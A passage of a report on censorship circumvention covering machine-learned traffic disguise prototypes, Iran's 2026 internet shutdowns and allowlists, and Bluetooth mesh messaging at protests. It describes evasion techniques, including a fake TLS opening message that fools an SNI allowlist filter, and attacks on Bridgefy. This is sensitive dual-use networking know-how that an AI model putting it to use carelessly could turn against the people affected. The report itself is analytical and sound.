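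NetGuise can pad or delay packets, but can't shrink, split or reorder them. By default, it can add at most 30% more data and 50% more time. It therefore disguises some applications better than others. In a test that gave it the whole 30-packet window in advance, it passed internet calls off as video streaming 85% of the time, because padding can make call packets resemble the much larger streaming packets. It passed calls off as chat only 78.5% of the time, because chat differs mainly in its long pauses.

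The researchers tested NetGuise on recordings of mobile apps, VPN traffic and video streaming, against four classifiers trained on separate data. When the whole window of traffic was known in advance, the classifiers labeled 82% of the altered VPN connections as the chosen allowed application, compared with 3.8% for random padding. But a live tool has to send the first packet before the second exists. Under that restriction, the success rate fell to 33.2% on the VPN recordings and 5.6% on the mobile ones. The researchers present the 82% as an upper limit, and the two lower figures are more relevant to a protester using a phone.

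Hiding the original application is a weaker kind of success, but it may be enough in some places. In the live tests, the classifier failed to recognise the original application in 56% of VPN connections and 42% of mobile ones. Many of those connections would get through if a censor blocked only what it recognised. A censor using an allowlist would block them unless the classifier mislabelled them as an allowed application.

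### Editing pictures of traffic

*One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (Ling, Gan and Qian, 2026) describes FlowPaint, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. FlowPaint turns the headers of 1,024 packets into a picture, with one row for each packet and one column for each of 1,088 header bits. A bit set to 1 is orange, a 0 is purple and a missing field is yellow. Ling, Gan and Qian further trained an existing model that edits photographs according to written instructions, using 6,712 pairs of traffic samples. Each pair contains an ordinary version and one that an older evasion tool had altered. The user writes an instruction naming the kind of censor to evade, and the model edits the picture.

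In the researchers' tests, none of the model's raw output converted into valid traffic until a second program had recalculated checksums, sequence numbers and lengths. That program overwrites about three quarters of the model's edits. The rest affect fields such as the time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. FlowPaint leaves the packets' contents unchanged and its picture contains no timing, so it probably does little to change the features that CenShaper and NetGuise target.

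The assumed censor is again a trained classifier, this time one that reads headers and has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. A simple decision tree caught none of FlowPaint's connections, but a random forest, which averages many trees, caught 94–99% and a neural network 80–92%. FlowPaint did better than obfs4 against nearly all of these classifiers, but that is little help to a user because a censor can choose the random forest.

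Ling and colleagues reply that the random forest's score is an upper limit. At its normal setting, the forest also flagged about 25% of ordinary connections, which they say no state could tolerate. The 25% probably comes from the design of the test. In each round, the researchers left one ordinary protocol out of the forest's training, then used it for 200 of the 800 ordinary test connections. A forest that flagged all 200 of those and no other ordinary connections would have flagged exactly 25%. The omitted protocols included TLS, which any real censor would train on. The sample is also too small to test the stricter setting, because 0.1% of 800 connections is less than one.

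FlowPaint also passed three simulated rule-based filters modelled on the Great Firewall, two of which the researchers wrote themselves. None of the three circumvention systems has been tested against a working national firewall in published work.

### When the censor retrains

Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise against a censor over four rounds, using the VPN recordings. In each round, the censor retrained on NetGuise's latest output, and NetGuise then retrained in response. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round and to 43.5% after four. The censor gained less each time, and the researchers argue that catching the remaining cases would require blocking more legitimate traffic. But in every round, NetGuise had access to all 30 packets in advance, so a live version would have started from a much lower success rate.

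Examining more packets helped the censor more than repeatedly retraining its classifier. When the classifier examined 100 packets instead of 30, NetGuise's success fell to 26.1%, and the classifier still sorted unaltered traffic as well as before. However, the censor needs more memory to do this and has to decide later. CenShaper has a similar weakness after its twentieth packet. Its designers point out that censors have blocked tools based on the first packet alone, and that they could retrain the model on longer recordings. They would then have to match each disguise to what the user is doing, because a large download would be very slow if it had to follow the timing of a chat service.

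Hussain and colleagues also argue that retraining is harder for the censor than for them. A new disguise requires 160 recorded connections, whereas the censor has to keep up with every service a proxy might copy. They discuss an attack that could weaken this argument, in which a censor learns what a popular service's traffic looks like and then searches for the same pattern at addresses that don't belong to the service. They think this would take a lot of work, because the censor would need labelled examples of many services. Yet 99.8% of the newer TLS connections in their data showed the server's name unencrypted, so a censor at a gateway could collect labels automatically. A video service's traffic pattern at a rented virtual server would look suspicious in China, where the 2021 detector already concentrated on hosting companies.

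Real censors may not use classifiers like these. *Obscura* (Vilalonga, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that censors tend to prefer methods that need fewer resources than deep learning, such as listing proxies, probing servers and DPI. The Geedge leak is mostly consistent with this, since it shows fixed rules on packet sizes. However, the laboratory's work on recognising websites visited over Tor did use a neural network, Deep Fingerprinting, according to a catalogue page by Lantern (2026). The same type of network caught only 2% of CenShaper's schedules for unseen services and 13% when it had seen every disguise. For now, learned shaping is mostly a precaution in case censors adopt better classifiers.

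A disguise may work less well in the field than in the laboratory. CenShaper's recordings come from one American provider, and its designers recommend using a connection inside the censored country to record traffic from the servers to be copied, in case the local network leaves its own traces. Volunteers could do this. In October 2026, they were already sending measurements from 556 networks in Russia, 48 in Iran and 19 in China to OONI, a project that tracks blocking. But capturing individual packets on a phone would require full control of its operating system, which few users have.

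### What shaping costs

| System | Extra data | Extra delay | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenShaper | Padding in the first 20 data packets | About 9 ms at each of the user's two handshake steps, plus scheduled pauses of up to 5 seconds | 62 MB of memory and 0.25 ms per schedule on one processor core |
| NetGuise, live on VPN recordings | 3% | 50% over the first 30 packets | 1.2 ms per connection on a high-end graphics card |
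| FlowPaint | No added packets | About 1.9 seconds before the first data arrives | A model with 2.6 billion trainable values |

CenShaper is the only one of the three that seems light enough to run on an ordinary phone. Its slower handshake may itself be a fingerprint, though the designers say they can fix that by moving some of the encryption into faster code. Their performance tests measure computing time but not page load time.

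FlowPaint reached 3.05 gigabits a second in a simulator, compared with about 10.7 for simpler tools. That is fast enough for video, but the researchers used a top-end graphics card and left tests on common hardware for later. Ling and colleagues consider a short wait acceptable when the alternative is no access. This is more reasonable for someone sending a video to a journalist than for someone who needs to warn a crowd about a police line.

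Padding also uses network capacity that other people need. In one NetGuise test, where the original traffic exactly filled a link, padding raised demand to 124% of capacity and the link dropped 1.8% of packets. Padding could add to congestion at a demonstration, where the mobile mast is likely to be overloaded already.

### What deployed tools use

CenShaper, NetGuise and FlowPaint are research prototypes, and no major circumvention tool appears to shape its traffic with a learned model. Earlier systems that imitated traffic in elaborate ways also struggled to reach users. The survey *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) lists Lantern, Tor and uProxy as users of FTE, a simple method that makes encrypted data match the patterns DPI equipment expects. It lists no deployment for Marionette, which could also reproduce the statistics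 of real traffic. To make adoption easier, CenShaper is designed to run alongside existing proxies without changes to their code, and its designers discussed this plan with developers whose tools serve millions of people.

Lantern's samizdat protocol shapes traffic using padding based on the Chrome browser and small random changes in timing, according to documentation in Lantern's code repository, which doesn't mention a trained model. Lantern does use machine learning to choose proxies. *How Lantern Uses Adaptive Machine Learning to Outsmart Censors* describes a system that treats each combination of server region and protocol as a slot machine with unknown odds. The system favours combinations that have recently worked on a user's network and makes 20% of its choices at random, so that it can detect when a blocked option starts working again. It scores each option's speed relative to the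 others on the same network, because every proxy is slow from Iran and would fail a fixed standard. The undated post describes the system as "preparing for production deployment".

Disguising a proxy's traffic doesn't help once censors have blocked its address, and Lantern says they can find and block an address within hours. Lantern's learned selection system replaces a server with one at a new address when fewer than 10% of attempts to reach it worldwide succeed. CenShaper can also give a replacement proxy a new traffic disguise.

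Neither measure helps when the censor admits only listed addresses. Hussain and colleagues suggest imitating the traffic of services on Russia's allowlist, because the state wants those services to stay up. This makes sense in normal times, since a filter that blocked the disguised proxies could also break the listed services. During a mobile shutdown, however, a proxy that perfectly imitated a listed shop's traffic would still be unreachable unless its own address were on the list.

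## Iran's internet shutdown of January 2026

In January 2026 the Iranian government blocked almost every foreign address at once for about 90 million people, and circumvention tools stopped working however well they disguised their traffic. Protests over the economy had begun on 28 December. Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) cites estimates from the UN special rapporteur Mai Sato that the security forces killed at least 5,000 people and possibly as many as 20,000.

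### From slow connections to none

The first cuts, from 29 December, were local. People around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and universities lost service or found it too slow to use, while neighbouring districts stayed online. The same happened in parts of Shiraz, Isfahan, Mashhad and other cities. VPN developers told Filterwatch, a digital rights project that monitors Iran's internet, that their apps showed a successful connection but carried no data. On 2 January, OONI reported interference with QUIC, a protocol that many apps and websites use to load faster, at one operator after another. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), an analysis for the US network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that these disruptions were too small to show up in national traffic totals.

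The national shutdown began on 8 January. At 15:12 local time the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), the state firm that carries most of Iran's international traffic, started withdrawing the country's IPv6 routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach blocks of addresses. IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Within minutes Iran was announcing 98.5% less IPv6 address space, according to Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026), a joint technical analysis. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 carries less than 1% of the data entering Iran. At 20:00 traffic over the older system, IPv4, began to fall, and by 22:15 almost no traffic was crossing the border.

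Google Search and Google Images came back on 18 January, while nearly everything else remained unavailable. Cloudflare (2026) recorded brief recoveries on 21 and 25 January and a lasting one from 27 January. Filterwatch put traffic on 12 February at 58.9% of its earlier level, but traffic was unstable around that date. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's data showed a sharp drop around 11 February, after which traffic settled at about half its level of the preceding days. The paper counts the shutdown as ten days long, ending with the first signs of recovery on 18 January. Other groups count about 20 days, because most people had no usable connection until 27 January.

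### How outsiders knew where the block was

When a country withdraws its routes, as Egypt did in January 2011, routers elsewhere have no path to its addresses. Public collectors around the world record route announcements, so a withdrawal is easy to see. Their records showed that about 98% of Iran's IPv4 routes were still in place after 8 January.

IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, sends short test messages, called pings, to 4.2 million blocks of addresses worldwide at least once every ten minutes. Most devices reply automatically. On the evening of 8 January, responses from Iran fell to about 3% of their usual level. Routers abroad still had routes to Iran and were still sending packets there, so equipment at the edge of Iran's network was probably discarding them. Kentik and Cloudflare saw ordinary traffic collapse at the same time, so the devices hadn't merely stopped answering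 pings.

The authorities could make exceptions to the shutdown because they had kept the IPv4 routes, without which nobody could have had this access. On 9 January several universities got a few hours of access through a separate research gateway. From 13 January Madory saw traffic to TIC's own network rise and fall with the time of day, which suggests that people with permission were using it as a relay.

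The early withdrawal of IPv6 is harder to explain. Filterwatch thinks the authorities wanted to push traffic onto IPv4, which their DPI equipment handles better. That would have gained them only five hours of better surveillance before the total cut. The explanation makes more sense if they were already preparing the filtered network that followed. Iran was still announcing practically no IPv6 space in late May, which is consistent with this.

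These methods work poorly for small disruptions. Iranian operators put many customers behind shared addresses, so a test from abroad can't easily detect a slowdown in one neighbourhood. For the first ten days, reports from local people were more informative than any of the dashboards.

### Why the state cut its own network

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic internet meant to keep banks, shops, government services and Iranian messaging apps running when the country disconnects from the global internet. In January the authorities shut down this network too, along with text messaging and much of the telephone system. They even disconnected many "white SIM cards", which give officials and other favoured users uncensored access.

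Filterwatch infers that the state feared leaks from its own insiders and prioritised containing information over keeping the economy and administration running. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes the domestic cut as rushed. The authorities also appear to have wanted to stop people organising. In the first days, they disabled the messaging features of domestic apps, and phone calls worked for only a few hours a day, usually early in the morning before protests peaked, according to Filterwatch's *Starlink's Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation*.

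Pharmacies went back to paper prescriptions. Filterwatch cites losses of about 5 trillion tomans a day and says some 10 million people depend on the digital economy for their living. Its later report, *Under Fire* (2026), cites daily losses of only 400–600 billion tomans, but also a total of 90 trillion by the end of January, which equals 18 days of losses at 5 trillion a day. Text messaging returned on 15 and 16 January, and domestic services were recovering by the 17th.

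### Lists of services and lists of people

The authorities restored access through allowlists. On 12 January the state broadcaster published a list of sites available on the domestic network, including four Iranian messaging apps. By late January, the authorities also allowed foreign services including Google, Bing, Gmail, both main app stores, GitHub and ChatGPT. WhatsApp had mostly worked before the shutdown, but OONI's tests showed it was completely blocked afterwards. YouTube use barely recovered.

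A second allowlist covered people, and newsrooms and selected businesses got connections from 16 January. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, traders had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address for their connection and sign a pledge not to misuse it. State-aligned news agencies kept posting on Telegram and X throughout, and Mohammad Marandi, a professor who advises the government, gave video interviews to foreign broadcasters. The fact-checking group Factnameh noticed that a Telegram channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed on the day he condemned the protests. The timing suggests that access was a reward but doesn't prove it.

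Allowlists have technical weaknesses, and a popular trick in spring 2026 exploited a filter that approved a connection after reading the site name in its opening TLS message. According to Raaznet's *Iran's New Internet Censorship and Digital Surveillance Architecture* (2026), the user's software connects to a blocked site and sends a fake opening message that names an approved site but carries a sequence number far outside the range the server expects. The filter reads the approved name and lets the connection through, while the server ignores the fake message because of its number. The software then sends the real opening message.

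A filter can stop this trick by tracking the numbering of every connection, which takes more memory and computing power. It could also end each connection at the border and build a new one to the destination. Some users suspected Iran had started doing this, but Raaznet found the evidence insufficient. The trick also fails if the filter blocks the server's IP address as well as its name.

### Compared with earlier shutdowns

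| Shutdown | Length | What people lost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, fuel-price protests | About a week | Most international access, while the domestic network largely worked | Mainly withdrawn routes |
| September–October 2022, protests after the death of Mahsa Amini | 13 evenings in a row, about 100 hours | Mobile internet from 16:00 to about midnight | Cuts at the three main mobile operators |
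| June 2025, war with Israel | About two and a half days at its most severe, within a week of disruption | Up to 97% of traffic, while the domestic network worked | Filtering, with routes left in place |
| January 2026, nationwide protests | 10 to 20 days | International access and, at first, domestic services and phones | Filtering, with IPv4 routes left in place |

*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports rare measurements of the June 2025 shutdown from inside Iran. The researchers happened to be testing 9,000 websites from a rented server there when the war began. The QUIC protocol worked for practically every site in their first scan and for none in their second, just before the cut. The share of sites they couldn't look up over one version of the domain name system rose from 15% to 97%.

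They suggest that such changes could give warning of a shutdown, and the QUIC trouble of early January 2026 is consistent with that. But two cases aren't enough to base a warning system on. Someone would also have to check how often QUIC fails in Iran when no shutdown follows.

### What still worked

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was the main link to the outside world because its traffic bypasses Iran's gateways. Activists had smuggled in about 50,000 terminals since 2022, according to a New York Times report cited by Aceto and colleagues. Filterwatch estimates that shared terminals connected thousands of people during the shutdown. Owners risked up to two years in prison, according to Prakash (2026) in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, while Madory describes a recent law that treats Starlink use as espionage, punishable by death.

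Heavy jamming of Starlink began on the night of 11 January. Filterwatch found packet losses of 10–40% in affected neighbourhoods, mostly in Tehran, and none in others. Specialists on the ground thought the jammers were portable or mounted on vehicles. Many news outlets reported a nationwide loss of 80%, but Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces that number to an interview about the worst-hit areas. The authorities also seem to have broadcast false GPS signals to disrupt the terminals. The evidence is one terminal's logs, which recorded a 20% loss over 24 minutes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026).

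Jamming at these levels affects some uses far more than others. If losses are random, a packet needs about 1.7 attempts on average at 40% loss and five at 80%. Text messages can still get through with these retries, as can video files if the sender is patient, but a live call will break up.

VPNs and Tor had almost no route out during the total cut. Amnezia (2026), a VPN developer that says it has more than 300,000 users in Iran, saw connections to its free service fall almost to zero by 10 January. Filterwatch heard of a few working proxies, though nobody could vouch for their security. People shared the proxy settings, sometimes in the comments under articles on approved news sites.

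Psiphon, a free circumvention tool that switches between several connection methods, became important once traffic began to return. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that it passed four million daily users in late January. That figure doesn't separate users of Psiphon's own servers from those who connected through volunteers running its relay app, Conduit. It also seems inconsistent with OONI's tests, which found Psiphon still blocked after the shutdown and Tor unblocked. One possible explanation is that a user's app keeps trying different methods for longer than a brief test does.

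Aceto and colleagues describe Snowflake's design but don't say how many Iranians used it. Snowflake can't have helped much during the total shutdown, when phones in Iran couldn't reach its volunteers abroad.

To message each other within Iran, some people used a decentralised app hosted on servers there, and others used Bluetooth messaging. Filterwatch, which doesn't name the decentralised app, puts its users at hundreds of thousands and potentially millions, a range too wide to rely on. It says the app's infrastructure stayed up, although the same report describes the domestic network as down at first. Data centres may have kept running while their public services were off, or most of the use may have come later.

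All of these channels depended on people who could install software, share files or set up a server for their neighbours. In research by the digital rights group ASL19 and Gazzetta on the June 2025 shutdown, 76% of respondents said they had helped someone get connected. Filterwatch concludes that Iran has millions of informal helpers, but that follows only if the respondents were typical of the population. It recommends setting up more servers inside Iran before the next shutdown and making their traffic look like that of allowlisted services.

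### The wartime shutdown and the rest of 2026

On 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, traffic collapsed again, to less than 1% of normal. The IPv4 routes stayed up, as in January, but this time the allowlists were ready. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that by April the permitted traffic was orders of magnitude greater than in the January shutdown. A government spokesperson said in early March that access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further".

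Documents obtained by Filterwatch (2026) show that MCI, a major mobile operator, also introduced a paid, unfiltered service as the attacks began. Telegram channels advertised a code that people could dial to buy it for about 40,000 tomans a gigabyte. On 14 April the government officially launched "Internet Pro", which gives approved businesses and professionals international access. Some people with permission to connect shared their connections, and a drop in the remaining traffic on 15 March reportedly coincided with a crackdown on them.

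The government began restoring general access on 26 May, after 88 days. Two days later, the monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 40%, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Both figures can be right, because NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect and Kentik measures how much data they transfer. A phone that can reach Google but not YouTube counts as connected but uses little data.

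In June many VPNs were still ineffective or too expensive, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026). By September the authorities had returned international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az (2026), which also quotes first vice-president Mohammad Reza Aref saying that filtering undermines Iran's own security. But parliament was considering tighter controls. On 29 October the Tehran newspaper Etemad reported that a special committee was reviewing them, according to Galestan's *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (2026), published by an opposition coalition. Novak's *Iran's Internet* (2026), published on another opposition site on 1 December, described rising prices, continued restrictions and a lucrative black market in VPNs. By then Iran's Freedom House score had fallen from 13 to 9 out of 100,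 level with China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda (2026).

### Where machine learning came in

The only documented use of machine learning in January was by observers. Cloudflare uses a trained classifier, along with other methods, to distinguish human visitors from bots. Using Cloudflare's data, Aceto and colleagues found that human web traffic from Iran had dropped to about 35% of its peak by 4 January, while the share from bots rose. They think people gave up on unreliable connections while bots kept running. A public holiday on 2 January complicates the comparison, but the data showed a disturbance four days before the national shutdown.

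There is no public evidence that Iran's censors used machine learning to carry out the shutdown, and they didn't need it to discard every packet. They could also enforce the allowlists without it, by matching addresses, site names and SIM cards. According to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf region, Iran's protocol filter lets through three kinds of traffic and blocks the rest, which is also a fixed rule.

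The evidence on finding VPN servers is more ambiguous. Amnezia says officials used to collect server addresses by hand. After January, according to the company, DPI equipment began flagging them automatically with Russian help, while operators still decided what to block. This is one company's account, and the equipment could be using ordinary signatures rather than machine learning. Raaznet describes a leaked plan for reopening the internet in stages, which is attributed to the Iranian technical group Amnafzar Gostar Sharif and mentions "behavioural" signatures. Nobody has independently authenticated the document. A behavioural signature could come from a trained model or be a hand-written rule about packet sizes, like those in Geedge's code.

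The only evidence that Iran used advanced tools to trace Starlink users is a vague official claim. In March, the intelligence ministry said it had found hundreds of terminals through intensive use of advanced technological tools, which it didn't identify, according to The New Arab's *Iranian intelligence seizes hundreds of Starlink devices as internet blackout continues* (2026). In November 2025, Iran had told a UN telecommunications panel that it was struggling to locate terminals, according to a news report on LexisNexis (2026). Some known methods are much simpler, such as looking for dishes on roofs. In Yazd province, the authorities froze 61 bank accounts linked to Starlink users but seized only six devices, which suggests that they were following payments. Experts cited by Bloomberg (2026) said the effort to find terminals had not fully succeeded.

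Better classification could still lower the cost of repression. Factnameh estimated that the spring shutdown cost the Iranian economy about $40 million a day, which is more than Roskomnadzor's whole machine-learning project cost (roughly $25 million). If a filter could reliably tell a protester's VPN from an exporter's, a government could afford to block protest messages for months, because trade and banking would stay online.

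The Iranian government might not trust a machine-learning filter at the height of an uprising, because even a good classifier misses some connections, and one may be enough to get a video of a killing out of the country. In January the authorities cut off even many of their own privileged users, so they were evidently unwilling to take that risk. They would probably find a classifier more useful in the long periods of partial access before and after a total cut, when the economic damage builds up and officials have to decide connection by connection whom to let through.

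## Bluetooth mesh messaging in protest crowds

When Iran cut off the internet and much of its phone network in January 2026, some people kept in touch over Bluetooth mesh networks. These networks have no operator that a government could order to shut them down, but a dense crowd can overload them.

### How a message crosses a crowd

Suppose a marcher types "police at the north gate". The phone sends the message over Bluetooth Low Energy, a power-saving form of Bluetooth, to nearby phones running the same app. Each one stores a copy and passes it to its own neighbours. This method, called flooding, does not require knowing where the recipient is.

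*Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (Schmidheiser and Radenkovic, 2025) describes the standard method for keeping phones from repeatedly sending each other the same message. When two phones meet, they first swap lists of the messages they hold, and each then requests only the ones it lacks. When a phone's message store (its buffer) fills up, the phone deletes the oldest messages. If a protester walks from one group to another, their phone passes on the messages it picked up earlier, so a message can cross a gap too wide for radio, but only at walking pace.

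Estimates of range vary from 10 to 300 metres. *Need to communicate while offline*, a guide by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), gives about 100 metres for Bluetooth and warns that the signal passes poorly through dense objects. Everill's *Bitchat* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, the Twitter co-founder who created the mesh app Bitchat, claims 300 metres for it. Researchers who simulate protests have assumed 10 metres. Bitchat's documentation limits a message to seven hops, so it could travel 700 metres by RSF's figure but only 70 by the researchers'.

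Listening for nearby phones also uses power. *Bluetooth Mesh under the Microscope* (2019) notes that continuous scanning quickly drains small battery-powered devices, and RSF warns of the same problem on phones. Bitchat saves power by switching the phone's radio on and off, but the phone can miss a neighbour while the radio is off. Protesters may be out all day with nowhere to charge, and when a phone dies, the mesh loses a relay as well as a user.

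### Why flooding overloads the air

Suppose 1,000 phones each send one message a minute, and flooding carries every message to everyone. Each phone transmits its own message and relays the other 999, so it makes about 1,000 transmissions a minute.

1,000 phones × 1,000 messages = 1,000,000 transmissions a minute

With 2,000 phones, each makes about 2,000 transmissions, and the total is 4 million. Total traffic therefore grows with the square of the crowd.

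A single phone can easily handle 1,000 messages a minute, which at 250 bytes each is only about 33 kilobits a second. But phones close together share the same airwaves. If all 1,000 phones are within range of one another, their combined traffic is about 33 megabits a second, while a single Bluetooth Low Energy link carries at most about two. Several links can run at once on different channels, but some transmissions still collide, and phones then resend the lost packets, which adds to the traffic.

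Having that many phones in range is realistic. Inyangson, Radway and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Amigo* that a crowd packed at 0.2 square metres per person puts about 1,600 phones within 10 metres of each other. Sparse crowds have the opposite problem, with gaps too wide for messages to pass from phone to phone.

### Bridgefy's security failures

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, news reports promoted Bridgefy, a messaging app that uses flooding, as impossible for authorities to block. For *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), researchers interviewed 11 Hong Kong protesters and found that they relied heavily on Telegram and WhatsApp. Some tried Bridgefy when Telegram went down, but it couldn't handle the load.

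*Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021) examined Bridgefy's Android app as it stood in January 2020 and found that an attacker could track users and map who was in contact with whom. The app didn't check that an encryption key belonged to the person it claimed to, so an attacker could impersonate anyone or secretly intercept messages between two people. The encryption was weak enough for an attacker to read private messages. A single malicious message could shut down the whole network. The researchers confirmed these flaws with working attacks, but they didn't report anyone using them against protesters.

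The researchers told Bridgefy about the flaws privately in April 2020 and published them in August, when the company still hadn't fixed them. In October Bridgefy switched to Signal's well-tested encryption protocol.

This didn't solve the problem. *Breaking Bridgefy, again* (Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson, 2022) described an attack that could read private messages about half the time. It exploited a flaw in how Bridgefy used the Signal protocol, not in the protocol itself. Attackers could also still track users, forge messages to the whole crowd, and disconnect any phone from the network by sending it a single crafted message. Bridgefy fixed the message-reading flaw in August 2021, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it had fixed the others. The company kept promoting the app for high-risk users, including during Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

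Bridgefy later commissioned an outside security review, which 7ASecurity carried out in December 2022 and January 2023 with funding from the Open Technology Fund (*Pentest Report*, 2023). RSF now recommends the app but warns that its initial registration could be a risk for people who want to stay anonymous.

### Amigo's keys and cliques

Amigo is a research system that tries to improve both security and routing. It is designed for private groups of fewer than 200 people, because the Hong Kong interviews showed that protesters mostly talk in groups and need to remove an arrested member quickly.

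Each group shares a key that encrypts its messages. Amigo arranges the members' keys in a branching tree, so replacing the shared key requires far fewer encrypted values than there are members. A mesh may deliver key updates in the wrong order, so each phone adds the new key material to the old, which gives the same result in any order. Messages carry no readable sender or recipient, so each phone tries its own keys on every message and keeps the messages it can open. On a cheap 2020 phone, removing someone from a group of 200 took less than 26 milliseconds. But if a phone misses an update, its owner is locked out until another member adds them again.

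To reduce traffic, Amigo uses GPS to divide the ground into squares three metres wide. The phones in a square form a clique and elect a leader, and only the leaders swap messages with other cliques. The phones form new cliques every five minutes, and the election takes the first minute of each round. False GPS signals like those Iran appears to have broadcast in January could put phones in the wrong cliques.

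Inyangson and colleagues simulated an hour of a protest with 100 phones, each sending one message a minute to a group of 25. They based the crowd's movements on a guide written by Hong Kong protesters. Unlike earlier mesh simulations, theirs modelled radio collisions. Each phone had a range of 10 metres and a buffer of 5,000 kilobytes, and used Wi-Fi Direct, which is much faster than Bluetooth.

| Crowd | Messages delivered by flooding | Messages delivered by Amigo's cliques | Packets sent, flooding | Packets sent, cliques |
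|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 100% | 100% | 423 million | 13.6 million |
| Gathering | 100% | 100% | 417 million | 13.0 million |
| Human chain | 100% | 99.9% | 34.7 million | 14.4 million |
| March | 87% | 73% | 50.6 million | 6.2 million |
| Building a barricade | 27% | 2.5% | 11.1 million | 87,000 |
| Facing a police line | 3.3% | 0.6% | 436,000 | 12,000 |

Amigo greatly reduces traffic in a compact crowd without losing messages. In a march, it delivers fewer messages than flooding. Both methods fail when people spread out to build a barricade or face the police, which is when a warning may matter most.

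Flooding sent far more packets than the simple square law predicts. If each of 100 phones transmitted every message once, the hour would take 600,000 transmissions. In the standing crowd, flooding sent about 700 times that many packets because phones repeatedly swapped their entire buffers. Only 21% of those packets arrived, but there were so many copies that every message got through. Letting phones compare message lists first, as in the standard method, barely reduced the number of message packets, and the lists added more traffic than they saved.

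Buffer size also affects delivery. One hundred phones produce 25 kilobytes of messages a minute, so a 500-kilobyte buffer fills in 20 minutes. In the simulated gathering, delivery rates dropped sharply at that point, as phones began deleting messages before passing them on. With 1,000 phones, the same buffer would fill in two minutes.

Nobody has run this kind of simulation for a very large protest. A single run with 250 phones took a week on a powerful cloud computer. In *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022), Perry and colleagues reported that their system could support more than 3,000 people sending a message every minute, but their simulator ignored radio collisions. Amigo's results suggest that number is optimistic, but they don't establish the true limit.

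The results for sparse crowds are also uncertain. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026), in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests*, reran Amigo's code with similar settings. In the police-line scenario, messages reached an average of about 18.5 of 24 recipients, or 77%, compared with the 0.6% reported in the original paper. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic note the difference but don't explain it.

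They also extended Amigo so that each phone learns which neighbours connect separate parts of the crowd and which are overloaded. The phones learn this from running averages and simple formulas, not a trained model. In a march with very small buffers, 8% more messages reached at least one recipient, but with large buffers the gain disappeared. Even with large buffers, a message in a march took 78 seconds on average to reach its first recipient and about four minutes to reach 90% of its recipients, by which time the marchers would have walked 300 metres.

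This method weakens privacy because phones need permanent identifiers and a stored history of which other phones they have met. A seized phone could therefore help police work out who was in a crowd. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic say a real app would need a different approach. They also rejected routing methods that learn from what messages are about, because an attacker could use the pattern of interests to find a particular person.

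### Briar and Bitchat

Briar and Bitchat differ most in who carries a message. Briar synchronises messages directly between the phones of people who have added each other as contacts, over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and uses Tor when the internet is available. It doesn't relay messages through strangers' phones, which keeps radio traffic low and reveals less to strangers, but means a private message can't cross a crowd through other people's phones to reach a friend. Briar therefore suits a small group that meets regularly. It encrypts the contacts stored on the phone and is available only for Android.

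Bitchat relays messages through any nearby phone with the app, and users don't need an account or phone number. If the recipient is in range, the app delivers a private message directly. Otherwise, it floods the message through the mesh, and each phone keeps a compact record of packets it has already seen. Anyone nearby can read and write to a public channel, which makes Bitchat better suited than Briar to a crowd of strangers but also easier to abuse. With an internet connection, Bitchat can also send messages through Nostr, a network of independent relay servers.

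Dorsey announced Bitchat on 6 July 2025 as a weekend project to learn about Bluetooth meshes. The security researcher Alex Radocea soon found that it didn't tie a user's identity to their encryption keys, so an attacker could pose as a trusted contact. Radocea also suspected that AI had written much of the code, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. Dorsey had published the code with a warning that no outsider had reviewed its security, but he was also discussing its use at protests in Kenya.

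*Building secure messaging is hard* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, advised people not to rely on Bitchat for anything sensitive. It also defended the developers against the charge that they didn't take security seriously, since they had fixed one memory error in under four hours. On 15 July Dorsey said the app now used Noise, an established framework for setting up encrypted connections. IBTimes UK's *Jack Dorsey Drops Bitchat on App Store* reported that the app reached Apple's App Store on 28 July. According to release notes for the Android version, reproduced in TechSpot's *bitchat*, the new encryption has forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals today's keys can't decrypt yesterday's messages.

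By August 2026, Bitchat's documentation claimed forward secrecy for live conversations but not for messages that other phones store for later delivery. This exception is significant because recipients in a mesh are often out of range. Everill's January 2026 article still lists the original flaws without mentioning the move to Noise, so some published warnings about Bitchat describe an older version. But Bridgefy's experience with the Signal protocol shows that an app can adopt good encryption and still use it incorrectly.

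### Downloads and actual use

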